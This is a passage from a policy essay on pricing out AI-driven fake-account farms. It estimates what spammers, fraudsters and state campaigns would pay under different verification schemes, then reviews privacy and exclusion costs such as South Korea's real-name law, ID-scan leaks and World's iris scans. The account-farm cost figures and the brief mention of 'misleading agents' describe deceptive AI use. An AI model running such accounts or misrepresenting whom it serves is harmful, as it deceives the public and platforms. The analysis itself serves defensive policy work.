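The $25 per credential is the least certain price. An operator who needs 12,200 credentials in a year has to find 12,200 people willing to lend theirs, and would probably have to offer more after recruiting the most willing. At $100 each, the credentials would cost about $1.2 million.

### What AI has saved the operator

The operator also has to pay for the text the accounts post. If each of the 1,000 accounts posts ten times a day, the operator needs 3.65 million posts a year. Suppose a language model reads and writes a total of 1,000 tokens for each post, including the discussion it is replying to. At $3 per million tokens, the price Xu and Li assumed, the text costs about $11,000 a year. A cheaper model would reduce that.

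This is nine times the cost of verifying the accounts at the UK price, but far less than the cost of paying people to write the posts. At one post a minute, the writing would take nearly 61,000 hours and cost $730,000 at $12 an hour, so using AI saves about $719,000. The Japanese verification price, the subscription, the deposit and the credential together add only about $582,000 when accounts last 30 days. Even if a platform imposed all four, an operator would still pay less than when people had to write the posts.

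### Spammers and fraudsters

Small charges can still ruin a business with thin margins. The bulk advertiser described earlier earns 0.15 cents a post, so an account that posts 50 times a day, the limit for free accounts on X, brings in 7.5 cents a day. The table shows how long an account must last to earn back what it cost, ignoring the cost of the text.

| Cost of the account | Days needed to recover it |
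|---|---|
| 10 cents (UK verification) | 1.3 |
| 26 cents (US verification) | 3.5 |
| $4.93 (Japanese verification) | 66 |
| $10 (lost deposit) | 133 |
| $25 (rented credential) | 333 |

If the platform closes such accounts within a month, the advertiser can afford British or American phone numbers but not Japanese ones. If it closes them within three days, the advertiser loses money even with an American number. A platform can therefore drive out this kind of spam by charging a modest fee, closing accounts fairly quickly, or combining the two.

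Fraudsters may earn far more from each account. Someone who makes $1,000 from one victim can rent 40 credentials and still break even. Limiting how many strangers an account can contact and acting quickly on reports would work better against them than raising the price of joining.

### States and the firms that work for them

Few influence campaigns have a documented budget, and the best-known figure is ten years old. According to a US indictment from February 2018, the wider operation that included Russia's Internet Research Agency had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016, or about $15 million a year. That money also paid for work aimed at Russians and at other countries, so the campaign aimed at Americans cost less.

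Some campaigns have much smaller budgets. *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had allocated about $2 million to a campaign in which a political marketing firm used hundreds of fake accounts to target US lawmakers. The ministry denied involvement.

Running 1,000 accounts would cost about $593,000 a year, including the text and every charge in the 30-day example, with Japanese verification. That is about two weeks of the Russian budget, or 30% of the Israeli one. A government that considered the campaign important could pay the charges, but they would be a serious expense for a firm working for a fixed fee, which might use fewer accounts or turn the job down.

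The charges would still limit how many accounts even a government could run. $15 million would keep about 1.2 million accounts active for a year if the operator paid only for British verification and AI text, but about 25,000 with all the charges. Running 200,000 accounts, the size of the farm X found in August 2026, would cost about $119 million.

But a campaign may need far fewer than 25,000 accounts. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. If platforms raised charges until a state couldn't afford a campaign of that size, they would price out most honest users first, as Friedman and Resnick's example of the rich and poor players suggests.

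Firms are also easier to deter by other means. A marketing company can lose clients, face a lawsuit or pay a fine if somebody exposes its fake accounts, and the British ban on SIM farms applies to any firm that keeps one in the country. A foreign government has less to fear from a British court. It may also control phone companies and issue identity documents, so phone checks and document-based credentials from that country are only as reliable as its government.

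A state can also spend its money on real people, and a fee on fake accounts would not raise that cost. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over a scheme that paid nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators.

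## Who loses privacy and who is shut out

A well-funded operator can treat fees and identity checks as business expenses. Honest users face the same rules, and they can lose privacy or access as well as money. Two rules that cost an operator the same amount can therefore have very different effects on everyone else.

### Seven kinds of harm

Users can lose privacy in three ways. The platform may learn who they are. Someone may link their accounts on different sites, even without learning their names. A stored record may leak, or a state may demand it, perhaps years after the check.

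Rules can also shut out people who can't afford the charge, lack the right document or device, have a disability that keeps them from passing a test, or are new and have no record. In the table, "some" means the harm depends on how a platform applies the design.

| Design | Platform learns identity | Accounts linked | Record leaks or is demanded | Money | Documents or devices | Disability | Being new |
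|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on activity | No | No | No | No | No | No | Some |
| Fee or deposit paid by card | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Reputation threshold | No | Some | Some | No | No | No | Yes |
| Upload of an identity document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | No |
| Video liveness check | Some | Some | Some | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlinkable personhood credential | No | No | Some | No | Yes | Some | No |
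| Delay or prompt | No | No | No | No | No | Some | No |
| Ranking by independent agreement | No | No | Some | No | No | No | Yes |
| Detection of AI accounts | No | Some | Some | No | No | Some | Some |

Caps and prompts do the least harm, but an operator can easily evade them by opening more accounts. Designs that make extra accounts harder to open tend to burden honest users more.

### South Korea's identity-verification law

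From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. Users could still appear under a nickname, but their identities were on record. In 2009 the government extended the law to every site with at least 100,000 daily users, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. The aim was to reduce abuse after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*).

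Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* compared two political forums. On the one where people used nicknames, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after. It had risen from 6.0% to 6.7% around the same date a year earlier. On the other forum, which already displayed real names, the share stayed at about 4.7%. This is fairly good evidence that the law made people on the first forum more polite, though the study covers only two sites.

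Other studies found less improvement. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) found that abuse fell in replies after the law, but not in the posts that started discussions. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), the regulator's figures showed malicious comments falling only from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008.

Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, studied comments on 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign, when some sites had already stopped verifying users. Mandatory verification did not reduce abusive comments and was associated with more of them. Comments were less abusive when people chose to log in with a social media profile that others could see. But the sites decided whether to keep verifying, and people who volunteer their profiles may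 already be more polite.

The law's effect on participation is also uncertain. Woo and colleagues found fewer posts, replies and posters, but Cho and Kim noted that that study's data covered only ten days on either side of the change. On Cho and Kim's nickname forum, daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, then rose well above the old level over six months that included a presidential election. The daily totals don't show that some users left. Only 31% of people who had posted in the month before the law posted again in the month after, compared with 37% at the same time a year earlier.

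These studies show how identity checks affected abuse and participation, but they provide little evidence about Sybil attacks because none of them measured how many accounts each operator ran.

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of the websites Nate and Cyworld in South Korea, which had roughly 50 million people. Index on Censorship (2011) reported that the government then went ahead with plans to scrap the law, which made keeping identity records compulsory. The law wasn't the only reason such databases existed, since Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already verified people when they signed up.

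The Constitutional Court struck the law down unanimously in August 2012. Its decision, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2012), gave several reasons:

- Research that the regulator itself had submitted showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.
- The authorities could already trace offenders through network addresses and have illegal posts removed. A determined offender could defeat the identity check by using somebody else's name and number.
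- Users could move to foreign sites, and the regulator had exempted social networks, which were taking over from message boards.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number couldn't post at all.
- Sites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down. If nobody deleted the post, they might keep the records for ever, exposed to leaks and police requests.

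The court also thought that people unsure of what the law prohibited would stay silent rather than risk punishment. It objected to treating every citizen as a potential wrongdoer because a few people abused the internet.

One foreign site, YouTube, switched off uploading for its South Korean country setting in 2009 instead of verifying users, according to Open Net Korea's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023).

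The court struck down real-name rules for comments about parties and candidates on news sites in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). But nearly two years later it upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

Identity checks may also work better for some kinds of content than others. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two Chinese investment sites that introduced real-name verification at different times, and found that information quality improved on the site that had adopted it. People giving investment tips may have more reason than political commenters to worry that someone will trace a false claim to them.

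### What wikis lost by requiring accounts

Requiring an account can deter people even when the account is free and can be under an invented name. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis, sites that volunteers write together, on subjects such as video games and television shows. All were hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), and each had let people edit without an account before suddenly requiring one.

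Hill and Shaw tracked each wiki for about eight weeks on either side of the change. They estimated each wiki's existing trend and measured how far activity jumped from that trend when the rule began. They counted an edit as bad if another user later reversed it completely. The table shows their estimates for a typical wiki.

| Edits per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reversed | 44 | 10 | −77% |
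| Not reversed | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The rule worked very well against vandalism, but the typical wiki lost about six acceptable edits for every bad one it avoided. A measure of how much text survived later editing fell even further, by 44%. Existing account holders also contributed less, although the rule hardly affected them directly. Hill and Shaw suggest that edits by unregistered visitors, even poor ones, prompt regular members to contribute more.

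These are short-term averages, and acceptable edits rose on 50 of the wikis. The administrators chose to require accounts, so their wikis may differ from others. Hill and Shaw don't claim the results apply to wikis that never made the change.

On a site full of AI spam, requiring accounts might remove more bad edits than good ones. At the rates of loss seen on these wikis, that would happen if bad edits made up more than about 30% of the total, compared with 7% on the typical wiki. But an operator can have software register accounts, so the rule would probably stop a smaller share of AI spam than it did of casual vandalism. A site that required a document or a face scan would presumably lose more honest contributors than these wikis did, though we can't tell how many from their results.

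### Identity documents that leak

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an intruder had accessed customer-support records through a supplier. Photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs may have been exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The supplier, 5CA, used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. 5CA denied that its own systems had been breached, according to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025). The hackers claimed to have data on 5.5 million users, a figure Discord disputed.

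The support records could also include usernames, email addresses, network addresses and messages to staff, so a single leak could connect some users' pseudonyms to their legal names and photographs. The Discord leak affected people who had appealed, perhaps because the company had misjudged their age. A platform that asked people for a passport to prove they weren't bots would put those it had wrongly flagged at the same risk.

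A much larger case followed in 2026, when IDScan, a company that checks identity documents for businesses, confirmed a breach after a criminal marketplace offered scans of about 153 million North American driving licences. The journalist Brian Krebs had traced the scans to the company by looking up his own records and other people's, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026). In its notice to state authorities, IDScan gave a lower number, 13 to 15 million or more, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). The company was still investigating.

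These scans came from places such as entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. ID checks for social networks carry a similar risk, because a company needs to see a document for only a few seconds but may store the picture for years. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reported on a study of more than two dozen suppliers of ID-checking kiosks, which found that many published nothing about how long they kept images and often left the decision to their customers. In November, six members of Congress wrote to five identity-checking companies asking how they store and share data. One was Persona, whose work for Discord had drawn scrutiny in February, according to Fortune (2026).

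Leaks also make document checks less useful to platforms. If criminals can buy millions of genuine licence scans, a picture of a licence is weak evidence that its owner is opening the account.

### Regulators' orders against World

People can replace a stolen licence but not their irises. That is one reason why World's scans have met so much resistance from regulators.

In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in Spain. People had complained that World gave them too little information, scanned minors and didn't let them withdraw their consent. World accused the agency of bypassing EU law and spreading inaccurate claims about its technology, but a Spanish court left the ban in place. Later that month Portugal's regulator suspended the scans for 90 days, also citing the scanning of minors.

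In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning faces and irises there, after 8,302 people had taken part. The commissioner considered the images excessive, partly because staff could see that visitors were human. That is a good objection if the scans are only meant to show that someone is human, but staff can't see whether a visitor has already enrolled somewhere else.

World has also faced legal trouble for rewarding people with cryptocurrency for iris scans. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred the company from paying for scans, because the money could interfere with people's free consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data, finding that it had obtained their consent by offering a reward and had not properly assessed the risks. Such rewards put the most pressure to give up privacy on poor people, who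 would be shut out by a joining fee.

The regulator in the German state of Bavaria, which led the EU's investigation, ordered World in December 2024 to provide a data deletion process that complied with EU law. World appealed, saying that the order mostly concerned practices it had already abandoned, and asked the court to decide whether its newer methods made the data anonymous. The company says its scanner deletes the images after turning them into a code, which the company then splits into encrypted fragments held by separate organisations.

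Splitting the code makes theft much harder, because an intruder would have to break into several organisations. But the system can still recognise a returning person, which it must do to limit each person to one credential. This complicates deletion, because someone whose code World erases completely can enrol again and get a second identity. In 2024 World began letting people delete their codes after a six-month wait, which limits how often anyone could re-enrol this way.

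The regulators' concerns in these orders were what World collected, how it obtained consent and whether people could withdraw it. None of the orders was based on a leak of iris data.

### People without documents or suitable devices

The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity and about 2.8 billion have no digital identity they can use online. Many of the 800 million are children or have no internet access, so a social network that required identity documents would turn away far fewer likely users than that. But it would still turn away many refugees and poor people, who already have little public voice.

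Wealthy countries have a smaller version of the problem. Researchers at the University of Maryland estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million adult US citizens had no current driving licence and about 2.6 million had no government photo ID. A platform that accepted only driving licences would therefore exclude about eight times as many of these citizens as one that accepted any government photo ID.

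Requiring passkeys shuts out people without a fairly recent phone or computer, and allowing only one account per device or phone number shuts out the second person in a household that shares one.

Some disabled people fail tests that others pass easily. A blind person can't solve a picture puzzle, and someone with limited movement may be unable to turn their head for a liveness check or answer within a few seconds. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, has long warned about CAPTCHAs for this reason. Platforms can offer alternatives, but someone running AI accounts will choose whichever test is easiest to pass. A platform that offers an easier test for disabled users may therefore have to add another restriction, such as a lower cap on posts.

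### People who write or act through AI

A person with dyslexia may have a chatbot correct every post, and a migrant may use one to translate questions about housing. Detectors of AI text are likely to flag such users. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Detectors have changed since then, but even a perfectly accurate one would flag a post that someone had translated with AI.

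Author-neutral rules treat these users much better, since a cap or a fee applies equally whether or not someone uses a chatbot. Rules that reward visible effort are less fair. For example, requiring newcomers to a forum to introduce themselves in their own words favours fluent writers, yet an operator's AI can easily write such an introduction.

Requiring a living person at every step defeats the purpose of AI agents that openly act for someone. This is a minor annoyance for someone who wants an agent to compare sofa prices, but a serious obstacle for someone who can't use a keyboard and needs an agent to take part at all. Adler and colleagues worry about "misleading agents", which misrepresent whose goals they serve. An agent that shows it acts for a real person doesn't fit that description, even if it writes every word.

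A platform could let an AI agent share its owner's daily limit on contacting strangers. If the limit is 20, it covers the owner and the agent together. Someone who wants an agent to question 60 landlords would then have to wait three days, which seems reasonable because each message takes up a landlord's time whoever wrote it. But disclosure reduces the owner's privacy if the agent has to name them. A woman looking for a flat away from a violent husband may not want her agent to name her, and a credential that shows only that some person is responsible for the agent would suit her better.

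### How far unlinkable credentials help

Unlinkable credentials remove much of the objection to identity checks because they hide the user's name and any connection between the user's accounts. Adler and colleagues also argue that if AI accounts overwhelm online services, institutions may resort to something worse, such as systems that tie a person's legal identity to a complete record of what they do online. They note that Chinese authorities proposed a national system for linking online activity to legal identities in 2024.

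Adler and colleagues want policymakers to decide which services should accept a personhood credential in place of an identity document. That could keep many documents out of storage. It wouldn't have helped Discord, which needed to know users' ages, unless the credential also proved that its holder was over 18 and revealed nothing else.

The protection is weaker against a state that can compel people. Under the scheme described earlier, Ana's phone calculates her number on each site from her private key and the site's name. If the police make her hand over the key, they can calculate that she is 4821 on the forum and 9067 on the marketplace, and demand the records of both accounts. They could then trace her old posts as well as her new ones. A violent partner who got hold of the key could also calculate her numbers, and could recognise her accounts if the sites displayed them. If she had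 instead opened the two accounts with unrelated passwords, no single secret would reveal both.

A government could also order an issuer to record which key belongs to which person, and South Korea's law shows that a democracy may require such records. Careful design can keep an issuer from holding them, but a legislature could later require a different design. Adler and colleagues say that free expression depends on people's confidence that their credentials are private. People who don't trust the system may stay silent even if it works as promised.

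Losing a credential can also lock people out until the old one expires. Suppose a platform has a million members, 5% of them lose their credentials each year, and credentials last six months. The average wait would be three months, so about 12,500 people would be locked out at any time. People who are homeless or have fled their homes probably lose phones more often than most. A recovery system would shorten the wait but reduce privacy somewhat.

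A small number of issuers would also have great power over who can take part. If one issuer served 100 million people and wrongly refused one in 1,000, then 100,000 people could not join any site that required its credential. Adding issuers would give these people other chances, unless every issuer required a passport or a face scan, but it would also loosen the limit on accounts. A platform could let people join without a credential under a stricter cap, such as five posts a day. An operator could open such accounts too, so the platform would have to set the cap low enough that even a large number of them would be of little use.
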